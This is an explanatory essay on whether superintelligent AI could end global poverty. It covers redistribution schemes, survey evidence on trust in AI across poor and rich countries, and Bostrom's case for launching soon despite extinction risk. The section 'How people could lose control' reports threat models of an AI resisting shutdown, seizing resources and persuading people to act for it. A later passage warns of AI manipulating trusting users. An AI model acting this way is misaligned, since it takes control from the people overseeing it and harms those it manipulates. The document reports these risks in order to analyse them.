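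- **Collapse:** the AI economy needs neither the labour nor the custom of most people in poor countries. Colonial rulers needed people to exploit, but the owners of AI could bypass them and take only land and minerals.
- **Middle ground:** people who are already well off gain most, while informal workers gradually lose access to credit, insurance and public services.

They consider the middle ground most likely. They also expect rich, well-connected people in poor countries to do well, so the main divide could be within Nigeria as well as between Nigeria and the United States.

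There is little evidence for this. The paper's maps of income, corruption and population show that most people live in regions with low output and weak institutions, but that was true before AI. The paper cites other research but has no new data on whether AI lenders or insurers turn away people whom human ones would have accepted. Researchers could test this by comparing a bank's decisions before and after it adopted AI.

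AI can also make people more visible, as it did in Togo's cash programme, and a lender could use similar phone data to decide whether to lend to a tomato seller with no accounts. This wouldn't help people without phones, so the hypothesis is most plausible for the very poorest. Visibility is also dangerous, because a government can use the same methods to find its critics.

A tomato seller who has never had a bank loan loses nothing when an AI system refuses her one, but she would be worse off if wholesalers who used to trade with her on trust began to require digital records. AI companies still depend on poor countries. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, write that these countries supply minerals and insecure, low-level data work, while a few companies in rich countries capture the value. This looks more like exploitation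 than irrelevance, though many of the data workers would probably be worse off if AI took over their work.

### Sharing AI income within a country

People who can't earn a living would need some other income, and a country with a booming AI economy could afford to provide it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that growth from AI would let governments collect more tax without raising tax rates. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers an economy that grows tenfold while ordinary households' share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so their consumption halves. If the government taxes the owners of AI and gives the money to these households, their consumption can instead rise to 3.5 times its original level, even if taxing and paying out wastes much of the money.

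The best way to raise the money depends on what remains scarce. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals using a simple model. Output (Y) depends on physical capital (K), such as robots and chips, and on thinking, which people (H) or AI software can do:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Workers keep a substantial share of income as long as some essential tasks need people. Once AI can do all the thinking, human work is no longer scarce, and neither is software, because companies can copy it onto every available machine. The supply of robots and chips then limits output, and nearly all income goes to their owners.

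Growiec and colleagues conclude that two policies would do most to reduce inequality. One is a universal basic income funded by taxes on capital. The other is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the machines or the companies that own them.

The tax matters as much as the payment. Suppose an owner earns $100 and a neighbour earns nothing. Paying each of them $10 leaves the gap at $100. Taxing the owner at 50 percent and dividing the money equally between them leaves the owner with $75 and the neighbour with $25, which cuts the gap to $50. The payment also has to grow with the economy. If the economy grew 18 percent a year, a fixed payment would fall to about a fifth of its original share of the economy in ten years.

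Basic capital would grow automatically, and owners might have less reason to move their money abroad than under a heavy tax. But Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. A poor family therefore couldn't sell its share to pay a hospital bill.

*Position* proposes a token tax, a charge on each small unit of text an AI model processes. Growiec and colleagues think this could reduce inequality at first but would raise less and less revenue as software's share of income fell. They see a larger role for consumption taxes during the transition, and note that land taxes are hard to avoid because nobody can move land abroad.

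These policies depend on governments wanting to share, which Drago and Laine doubt. *Position* urges governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early could help, since Eibl and Hertog note that welfare programmes tend to last once people depend on them. Half-measures may be dangerous in fragile countries. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing a small part can trigger it. It also finds that paying people directly is the most effective way to prevent conflict.

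Even a generous payment could leave people poor if the things they need stayed scarce. Bostrom has argued that a tiny share of an enormous economy would make everyone rich. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, replies that most of the growth might be in things like online services, while companies competed with people for land and energy. If incomes doubled and food prices rose fivefold, people would go hungry, as labourers did in Bengal. Better crops could prevent this, but the risk is a good reason to tie payments to the price of food.

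### Machines with foreign owners

Poorer countries have a further difficulty, because foreigners may own much of their capital. In Growiec and colleagues' model, the capital income that local people keep is:

(1 − tax rate) × (1 − foreign-owned share) × total capital income

Suppose robots in a country of 20 million people earn their owners $10 billion a year, foreigners own 80 percent of the robots, and the government taxes capital income at 30 percent. If the government can tax only the local owners, it raises $600 million, enough to pay everyone 8 cents a day. If it can tax the foreign owners too, it raises $3 billion, enough to pay everyone 41 cents a day. But the foreign owners might then move their robots to a country with lower taxes.

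Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can also make a country look more equal, because the richest owners live elsewhere. But total local income is lower, so measured inequality could fall even if nearly everyone is worse off.

### Who would pay people abroad

Most of the profits from AI would probably go to a few rich countries, and a parliament in one of them has no duty to spend its taxes on people in Niger. Growiec and colleagues model either the whole world as one economy or a single country whose foreign owners take their profits home. Neither model includes a government that pays people in another country. They say that governments would need to coordinate to stop owners moving capital abroad, and cite the view that full automation would require a basic income for the whole world. But governments could cooperate on collecting taxes and still spend all the money on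 their own voters.

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits worldwide is *The Windfall Clause* (2019), which proposes that companies promise to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly.

A promise to share very large profits costs a company little while such profits are unlikely. A company that sees a 1 percent chance of making $1 trillion, and pledges a tenth of it, gives up $1 billion on average. If the chance rises to 50 percent, the same pledge costs $50 billion. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that companies that signed would compete for a smaller prize, which could make them less reckless. But by late 2026 investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI in the hope of very large profits, so signing would probably cost a company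 much more than in 2019.

Even a generous windfall clause might not end extreme poverty. If companies donated a tenth of their windfall profits, those profits would have to reach about $3 trillion a year to cover the $304 billion cost of cash transfers. The companies would also have to choose to spend all the donations on the poor, when they could claim to benefit humanity by funding, for example, cancer research in Boston.

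OpenAI's history suggests that such promises may not last. According to Drago and Laine, the company originally planned to distribute profits above a certain limit to the world, but by April 2025 it was changing its structure to remove the limit.

The table compares the main proposals, including one to auction permits for building robots and chips.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Would it oblige anyone to pay poor people abroad? |
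|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies that sign | Only if the contract specified it |
| National fund like Norway's | The government that owns the fund | No |
| Basic income from a capital tax | Owners within the government's reach | Only under a worldwide scheme |
| Universal basic capital | Large companies, by handing over shares | Only under a worldwide scheme |
| Token tax | Companies that sell or use AI | No |
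| Auction of robot and chip permits | Companies that build them | No, each state would pay its own citizens |

Poor countries could try to claim a share themselves. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a basic capital fund on their sales in each country, which would make the contributions harder to avoid by moving abroad. This would work best for countries with large markets, such as India. If AI companies sold $100 million of services a year in Malawi and contributed 10 percent, each of its roughly 20 million people would get about 50 cents a year. If Malawi asked for much more, the companies could stop selling there and lose very little.

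Countries that mine copper or cobalt for data centres and robots have more bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of Congo could raise its mining taxes and pay the money directly to its people without a rich country's permission. But its government has had mineral income for decades, and most Congolese have seen little of it.

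## Whether poorer populations would trust an AI aligned to a narrow set of values

Even if the owners of a superintelligence wanted to share its benefits with the world, the people they wanted to help might refuse. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. A superintelligence would have the values of its makers or of a few rich societies.
2. People elsewhere would notice.
3. They would therefore distrust it.
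4. Without their trust, it could not end their poverty.

If all four premises are true, a superintelligence could do exactly what its makers intended and still fail the poor. But the argument depends on every premise. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent.

### Who makes the argument

Few writers argue that poorer populations would distrust a superintelligent AI aligned to a narrow set of values, and that this distrust would keep them poor. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) come closest in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, where they argue that supposedly universal principles for AI contain assumptions from rich countries, and that when developers leave out everyone else's priorities, "trust in AI falters". But they write about products and regulation, not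 superintelligence, and they don't claim that distrust would keep people poor.

Other writers hold one of this argument's premises. O'Neill and colleagues warn that AI trained on Western data could spread rich countries' values to poorer ones, a form of "algorithmic colonialism". Lechuga López and Lara list energy, political authority and trust in institutions among the things that intelligence alone can't supply. But they mainly fear that AI will ignore poor people, whereas this argument predicts that poor people will reject AI.

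The Stellenbosch chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, doesn't make the argument either. It requires solutions to be morally acceptable to everyone, and a footnote asks which human values a superintelligence should follow and what it should do when they conflict. Neither point is about trust, since villagers might trust an engineer completely and still refuse a dam that would flood their ancestors' graves.

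Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence. The Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* questions his assumptions that companies can simply provide access to everyone and that access is good for people. It mentions that he defended, in 2015, subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries. India's telecoms regulator blocked that scheme in 2016, after campaigners objected to a foreign company choosing which websites poor people could visit for free.

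### Whose values AI models express

Researchers have tested the first premise by giving language models the same questions that pollsters ask people. Mohammad Atari and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT in *Which Humans?* (2023). The more a country's culture differed from American culture, the less its people's answers resembled the model's. The correlation was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none.

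In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built a larger test, GlobalOpinionQA, from two international opinion surveys. The answers of the model they tested were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they told it to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved closer to those of people there but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who speak that language.

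In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues published a similar study of five OpenAI models in *PNAS Nexus*. All five expressed values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the instructions brought the later models' answers closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 percent of countries, but not for the rest.

These studies support the premise for models released up to 2024, which are much weaker than today's. They also measure a particular kind of value. Tao and colleagues, for example, asked about abortion, respect for authority and the importance of God. A model could disagree with most Nigerians about all three and still agree with them that children should have enough to eat. Differences in these values are therefore more likely to cause trouble over contraception or school lessons than over malaria treatment.

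Ariba Khan and colleagues found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' apparent cultural values changed considerably with the format of the questions. A model whose answers resemble those of Swedes when it has to choose from a list may resemble them less when it answers in its own words.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then used the choices to calculate how much the models valued each one. GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, which the first premise would not predict.

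Critics object to forcing a model to choose when it might have no preference between the options. The calculation can also make a slight preference look large. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that a model's preference score for an outcome rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved. If saving ten times as many people adds only 0.2 points, and saving Pakistanis scores 0.2 points higher than saving the same number of Americans, then one Pakistani life appears to be worth ten American ones.

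If the finding is real, people in Pakistan have little reason to complain about it, though Americans might. It would also suggest that a model can acquire values its makers didn't choose. Who built a superintelligence might then be a weaker guide to its values than the first premise implies.

Alignment researchers have not settled whose values a model should have. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers, found that most don't define values. Many leave it to others to decide whose values to represent, and some use no human input when they set the criteria for a well-aligned model. If developers never choose deliberately, whose values a model has will probably depend on its training data and the habits of a few companies.

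### Whether people would notice

Some of the values in an AI system look like technical settings. Anthony and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis. Its developers have to decide whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. The app in the earlier example tests 1,000 people, correctly flags nine of the ten who have the disease and wrongly flags 198 others. A stricter setting might find seven of the ten and wrongly flag only 50. This would spare 148 healthy people a trip to the clinic but miss two more sick people.

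A developer in California might choose the first setting because follow-up tests are easy to get there. The second setting might save more lives in a district with one overworked nurse. Patients would see only their own test results, so they could not know that anyone had made this choice, let alone object to it.

Anthony and colleagues cite an example from a rich country, the United States, where racial bias in commercial health care algorithms cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. A patient who was left out could not have discovered the bias from her own treatment. Researchers had to compare many patients' records to find it.

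People notice more easily when a system fails. Tanzania's government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair, but existing programs had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe. More than 95 percent of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt, so officials and scientists had to label local pictures by hand and train a new program. An official who saw the first attempt fail might well have lost faith in foreign AI, even though it failed because of unsuitable data and the developers' values may have been unobjectionable.

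People can also hear about an AI's values from politicians, preachers or rival companies, who may not tell the truth. The second premise is therefore partly a prediction about politics. A superintelligence could get a bad reputation even if its values were acceptable, or stay popular for years despite objectionable ones.

### What surveys find about trust

The largest recent survey found that people in emerging economies trust AI more than people in advanced economies do. If the argument were right, people in poorer countries should already trust AI less than people in the countries that build it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, which was partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57 percent trusted AI and 84 percent accepted its use, compared with 39 percent and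 65 percent in advanced economies.

The table gives average scores out of seven for some of the countries, and the share of each sample with a university degree.

| Country | Trust in AI | Belief that current laws make AI safe | Sample with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 5.2 | 78 percent |
| India | 5.2 | 5.3 | 87 percent |
| South Africa | 4.6 | 4.5 | 46 percent |
| United States | 3.8 | 3.4 | 56 percent |
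| Germany | 3.5 | 3.7 | 31 percent |
| Finland | 3.2 | 3.3 | 35 percent |

People around the world trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety or its effects on society. A student in Lagos, for example, might trust a chatbot to correct her English without wanting it to choose her government's policies. Another survey measured something closer to the third premise, whether people were confident that AI was being designed for good. The Star's *Study* (2025) reports that people in India, Nigeria and Pakistan were among those who expressed confidence, while people in the United States, Germany and Australia were less trusting. In China, 83 percent said they trusted AI.

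High trust might not last. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries with a survey from late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. As AI use grew, people's average willingness to rely on it fell from 4.3 to 4.0 out of seven. In Brazil, the share who felt worried rose from half to 75 percent, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71 to 44 percent. Gillespie and colleagues think people who use AI more learn more about its mistakes. This would explain why trust fell in both rich and emerging economies, whereas a clash of values with American companies would not.

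### Whom the surveys miss

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people online, so they could not reach anyone without internet access. Their 17 "emerging economies" include Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but no low-income country. Respondents in Nigeria, Egypt and China were also more urban than their countries' populations.

Education doesn't explain the whole difference in trust between emerging and advanced economies. The South African sample had fewer graduates than the American one but trusted AI more, and the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for age and education. But no adjustment can show how people who never took part would have answered. Suppose 30 percent of a country's adults are online, and 60 percent of them trust AI, but only 35 percent of offline adults do. An online survey would find 60 percent trust, when the true figure is about 43 percent.

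An older survey suggests this could be a serious problem. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39 percent said "mostly help" and 28 percent "mostly harm". In Eastern Africa, only 22 percent expected help and 51 percent expected harm. Harm was expected by 57 percent in both Kenya and Uganda and 62 percent in Tanzania.

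Among people without internet access, 28 percent expected AI to help, compared with 44 percent of those with access. In Eastern Africa, only 29 percent of people had used the internet in the past month.

This poll is weak evidence that leaving poorer countries out of AI development causes distrust, though Anthony and colleagues cite it for that claim. Gallup defined AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own, and didn't ask about who made them or what values they had. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*, 35 percent of people in low-income countries and 34 percent in lower-middle-income countries expected mostly harm. The United States has more influence over AI than any other country, yet 34 percent of people there also expected mostly harm.

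The poll's findings on religion fit the argument better. Among people who said religion was important in their daily lives, 32 percent expected AI to help, compared with 48 percent of everyone else. The difference remained among people with internet access and education beyond secondary school, where the figures were 47 and 64 percent. Religious people might expect AI to have secular values, or the idea of a thinking machine might make them uneasy whatever its values are. The poll can't separate these explanations.

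In 16 countries, people who had faced discrimination over race, nationality, skin colour or sex were also at least ten percentage points more likely to expect harm than those who had not. These countries included Norway, Denmark and Sweden, so minorities might not trust an AI even in the countries whose values are closest to its own.

The two surveys' results differ partly because the questions and respondents were different, and partly because ChatGPT appeared between them. Opinion in Kenya may have changed a great deal since 2021, and the best way to find out would be to repeat the old question now, face to face. Gallup interviewed people at home in 93 of the 140 countries and territories in the 2025 poll, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). Interviewers normally visit every third household along a route, and a computer picks which member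 aged 15 or over to question.

Even this method misses some of the poorest people. Gallup may leave out places that are too dangerous for its staff or reachable only on foot, by animal or in a small boat. As a result, nobody has good evidence about whether people in rural Sudan would trust an AI.

### When distrust has blocked help

Distrust has kept people from getting help in the past, but mostly for reasons other than a difference in values. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in its search for Osama bin Laden. When the news came out that July, the Taliban used it to turn people against real vaccines.

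Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* measures the damage by comparing children born at different times in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in the districts with more support, relative to the others. A 30 percent fall, for example, would mean that 42 percent of children had a vaccine instead of 60 percent.

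This is good evidence for the fourth premise, since the vaccines worked and children went without them. It only partly supports the third premise, because people became suspicious after a foreign government deceived them, and they would have had reason to be suspicious even if that government had shared their values. But the effect was largest where people had more sympathy for the Taliban's politics, so their values probably affected which story they believed.

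Distrust can also last for generations. Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments in Central Africa forced villagers to accept examinations and injections for sleeping sickness. The drugs had severe, sometimes fatal, side effects. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero, 2021) found that in areas with more of these campaigns, parents now vaccinate fewer of their children and people are more likely to refuse a free blood test. World Bank health projects have also been less successful there.

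Sometimes a government refuses help on behalf of its people. In 2002 Zambia rejected American food aid that contained genetically modified maize, although millions of Zambians were short of food. President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison. Officials also worried that farmers would plant the grain and that Europe would then stop buying Zambian crops. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted the maize on the condition that it was milled first, so that nobody could plant it.

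Mwanawasa's fear about food safety had little scientific support, but the fear of losing exports was reasonable, and milling solved that problem without anyone having to trust the donors. The World Food Programme found other food for Zambia, so the refusal mainly delayed aid. But a government that refused something only a superintelligence could make, such as a new vaccine, might have no substitute.

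In 2023 Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman, offered Kenyans tokens worth about $50 if they let a metal orb scan their eyes. Large crowds queued in Nairobi, and about 350,000 people signed up before the government suspended the project over concerns about privacy and security. In 2025 a Kenyan court ordered Worldcoin to delete the data.

Two years earlier, 57 percent of Kenyans had told Gallup that AI would mostly do harm. The crowds don't prove that these people had changed their minds, because someone who needs $50 may accept an offer from a company they don't trust. Poverty could therefore lead people to use a superintelligence they distrust, so one of the third and fourth premises could be true without the other.

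### Help that needs little trust

The harm from distrust depends on the kind of help people need. Stopping measles outbreaks requires about 95 percent of people to be immune, so the disease can keep spreading if one family in ten refuses vaccination. But when one farmer in ten refuses a better maize seed, the other nine still get bigger harvests, and the tenth can see the results before deciding whether to plant it the next year.

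Many of the benefits described earlier do not depend on people trusting AI. A family can buy cheaper medicine without knowing that an AI discovered it, and can spend a cash transfer without knowing how the government found the money. People usually trust a particular nurse, shopkeeper or relative and accept what that person recommends. A superintelligence that worked through such people might do much of what its supporters hope for, even where its makers had a bad reputation.

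The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Distrust would probably not stop a superintelligence from reducing poverty in most countries, but it could stop particular programmes. The programmes most at risk would be those that ask people for blood, fingerprints or personal records, or that need a government's permission.

Hiding the role of AI would be risky. If officials secretly used a foreign AI to choose who received cash, and a newspaper found out, people might turn against the whole programme. The CIA's deception damaged unrelated vaccination campaigns.

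### When people trust too much

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, have nearly the opposite worry. They list high trust in technology among the weaknesses of poorer countries, because a very capable AI could exploit that trust to manipulate people. The AI would know a lot about each user and could talk like a friend. They expect people with less education to find the manipulation harder to recognise, though their evidence comes from studies of misinformation, not of AI.

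Myanmar shows how quickly a country can come to depend on foreign technology. Less than 1 percent of its people had internet access in 2011, and about 44 percent did by 2020. The internet brought information and new ways to earn money, but people also used social media to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence. Fewer people might have died if users had been more distrustful of what they read online.

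In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, Nigerians and Indians were far more likely than Americans or Finns to think current laws made AI safe. Yet Abungu and colleagues report that many poorer countries have no data protection law or struggle to enforce the one they have. High trust in these countries may reflect people's hopes of benefiting from AI more than the protection they receive.

Whether distrust blocks help is therefore a separate question from whether it is reasonable. Villagers who hid from colonial doctors were probably right to do so, given the harm the injections could do. Their great-grandchildren lose protection against disease when they refuse a safe vaccine for the same reason. The Kenyan government's suspicion of Worldcoin cost some people $50 each and protected their data. If a superintelligence served only a few rich societies, distrust might be the best protection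 everyone else had.

A highly persuasive AI could remove that protection. It might win over nearly everyone without becoming more trustworthy, which would make the third premise false for a bad reason. Its influence could also be gradual. Abungu and colleagues compare AI with American television, which spread American ideas about relationships abroad. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that if an AI system helps form people's preferences, satisfying those preferences shapes people instead of serving them. A farmer's son who learned everything from an AI might feel no conflict with its values because he had adopted them.

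### Designing AI for different values

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people with different values instead of aligning it to one set of values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways to do this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Suppose a mother asks an AI whether her family should spend its savings on her daughter's wedding.

- The AI could set out the range of answers that reasonable people would give.
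- It could answer from a viewpoint that she chooses, such as that of her religion.
- It could give each answer as often as people in her society would, so that if 70 percent of them favour a big wedding, it recommends one 70 percent of the time.

Companies could also let different societies build their own AI. Anthony and colleagues count at least six language models developed in India, and mention SeaLLM and SEA-LION, which are designed for Southeast Asian languages. A local model can represent its users better, but a small one couldn't do the work of a superintelligence. A local model built on a foreign one might also keep some of the foreign model's values.

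Another approach is to ask people what they want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow the resulting rules. This let the public take part, but it included nobody from a poor country. The PRISM project (Kirk et al., 2024) collected the views of 1,500 people on conversations with AI models. They came from 75 countries, an average of only 20 people per country, and all had to be online.

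Even a much larger exercise would need a rule for combining the answers. If every person had an equal say, Malawi's roughly 20 million people would have about a quarter of 1 percent of the total, whereas an equal say for every country would make each Malawian count about 70 times as much as each Indian. People who disagree about values may also disagree about which rule is fair, and a vote to settle that would need a counting rule of its own.

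Sometimes no answer has majority support over all the others. Suppose three equally large groups in a district disagree about how an AI should spend an aid budget:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herders | Clinics | Roads | Irrigation |
| Traders | Roads | Irrigation | Clinics |
| Farmers | Irrigation | Clinics | Roads |

If two out of three groups prefer clinics to roads, two prefer roads to irrigation, and two prefer irrigation to clinics, then two of the groups would prefer a different option whatever the AI chose. Even a superintelligence that predicted the effects of each plan perfectly could not avoid this, because the groups disagree about what they want, not about the facts.

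Pluralistic alignment therefore works better for advice than for sharing out money or land. An AI can give each family different advice about weddings, but it can't spend the same money on both a clinic and an irrigation canal. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* makes the related objection that any goal given to an AI favours some values over others, and so settles disagreements that democracies deliberately leave open. People accept losing an election more easily when they know there will be another one, but an AI that had already worked out the best compromise would have less reason to reopen the question.

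An AI that represents a country's values can also hurt people in that country. Suppose 70 percent of people there think unmarried women should not have contraception. An AI that followed the majority would refuse to help an unmarried woman get it, while one with more Western values would help her. Some poor people, especially those their own society treats badly, might therefore prefer the foreign AI. Someone has to decide which local values an AI may override, and pluralistic alignment doesn't specify who should.

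An AI serving millions of people with different values would have to learn what each of them wanted. It could do this efficiently by closely monitoring their messages, purchases and movements, but it would likely lose their trust by doing so.

Gillespie and colleagues found that trust in AI was most strongly associated with confidence in laws, safeguards and the organisations that run it, ahead of knowledge of AI or worry about its risks. This is a correlation, but it fits the cases from Pakistan and Central Africa, where people had good reason to doubt the institutions offering them medicine. Better institutions might therefore increase trust more than a model that expresses the right opinions would.

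Giving people a way to complain would be a first step toward trust. Anthony and colleagues write that technology companies usually keep their policy and responsible AI staff at headquarters, often in the United States, while their regional offices deal mainly with sales and daily operations. A woman in Kampala who loses a cash transfer because of an AI's mistake may find nobody nearby with the power to correct it. A local appeals office that could overrule the AI would help her whether or not the AI shared her values, and her neighbours could see from the office's records how often the AI was wrong.

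## Whether the poor should want the gamble taken

An appeals office can overrule an AI only while people still control the AI. Many researchers fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, and that it might kill everyone, including the poor people it was meant to help. A poor person could therefore expect superintelligence to end poverty if it went well, and still not want anyone to build it. But someone whose life is short and hard might have good reason to accept a risk that a comfortable person would refuse.

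### How people could lose control

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) writes that companies can probably build machines far better than people at everything needed to take over the world, and that they may do so soon. Unless developers manage to give such a machine goals that fit with human welfare, it may end up with different ones. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after someone has switched the machine off. An AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would therefore have reasons to prevent people from stopping it and to take the land and energy they need. It wouldn't need robots at first, because it could persuade people to act for it. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that if researchers build superintelligence with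 anything like today's methods, the expected result is human extinction.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, which he gives as a personal belief in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI for serious risks, puts the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" by the end of 2030 at roughly even unless developers deliberately slow down (Faisal (2026), *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. In a 2023 survey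 of thousands of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was 5 percent, and 10 percent on one version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

These figures measure different things. Jurkovic includes futures in which people survive but lose power, Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, and the survey predates most of the progress that alarms the other two. All are personal judgements, since nobody has any experience of superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton has suggested 10 percent over twenty years on one occasion and more than 50 percent on another.

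### The case for building soon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks people often compare the risk of building superintelligence with the wrong alternative. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but if the world declines to build superintelligence, about 170,000 people still die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who might die during the operation but will die of the disease without it.

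His first calculation concerns life expectancy. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who would live about 1,400 years if the yearly risk of death never rose. If p is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it lengthens the average life when:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

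This holds for any p below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would hold only for p below 33 percent.

The first calculation compares building now with never building. Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. In his simplest model, the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + c)

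Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and c is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table applies this formula to people with different numbers of years left to live, assuming the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Average years left | Best wait | Chance of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 years | 15 percent |
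| 40 | 9 years | 19 percent |
| 30 | 7 years | 24 percent |
| 20 | 4 years | 32 percent |

Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less time left and are more likely to die waiting. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but he says it doesn't disappear. Poor people also have less to lose and more to gain if their present lives are bad. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think they should, the best launch date is earlier still.

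Bostrom would develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers could learn much more about safety with the finished system to test. He warns that an earlier pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. A pseudonymous writer on LessWrong adds that a pause could scare away investors and make it very hard to start again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) considers never building superintelligence worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

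Superintelligence might also protect people from other catastrophes, such as engineered diseases. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total danger if AI is riskier than all other threats combined, and to increase it if AI is much less risky than those threats.

### What a year of delay costs

If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year. Extremely poor people are about a tenth of the world's population, so if they died at the average rate, they would account for about 6 million of those deaths. Delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to that many more deaths among them only if it could prevent every death as soon as it arrived. If it instead produced a vaccine that saved 400,000 children a year, each year of delay would lead to 400,000 more deaths, even if the vaccine took another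 five years to reach the villages that needed it.

These losses are large, but so is the expected loss from a catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths. Even if superintelligence would end all death immediately, waiting a year would save lives on balance if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A reduction that large seems achievable if the risk is 20 percent and safety research is going well, but it is impossible if the risk is only half a percent.

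Bostrom's simple model makes delay look more harmful than this. It gives people an average of 40 more years by assuming that one person in 40 dies every year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. The actual risk of death is low for most people and rises steeply in old age. His recommended waits are therefore probably too short, at least when the choice is whether to wait a few more years.

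### How much depends on living for centuries

Most of the gain in Bostrom's model comes from extremely long lives, not from escaping poverty. A woman in Niger might have 30 years left and a one in ten chance of getting the treatment that superintelligence invents. If the launch succeeds, she can expect an average of 167 more years (a tenth of the 1,400 she would have with the treatment plus nine tenths of the 30 she would have without it). By this measure she should accept any risk of catastrophe up to 82 percent. If the treatment added only 20 years to her life, she should accept at most 6 percent.

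It therefore matters a great deal whether more ordinary benefits reach her. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries would benefit most in his paper. But in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he remarks that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries, which is a reason to think she would be unlikely to receive these benefits.

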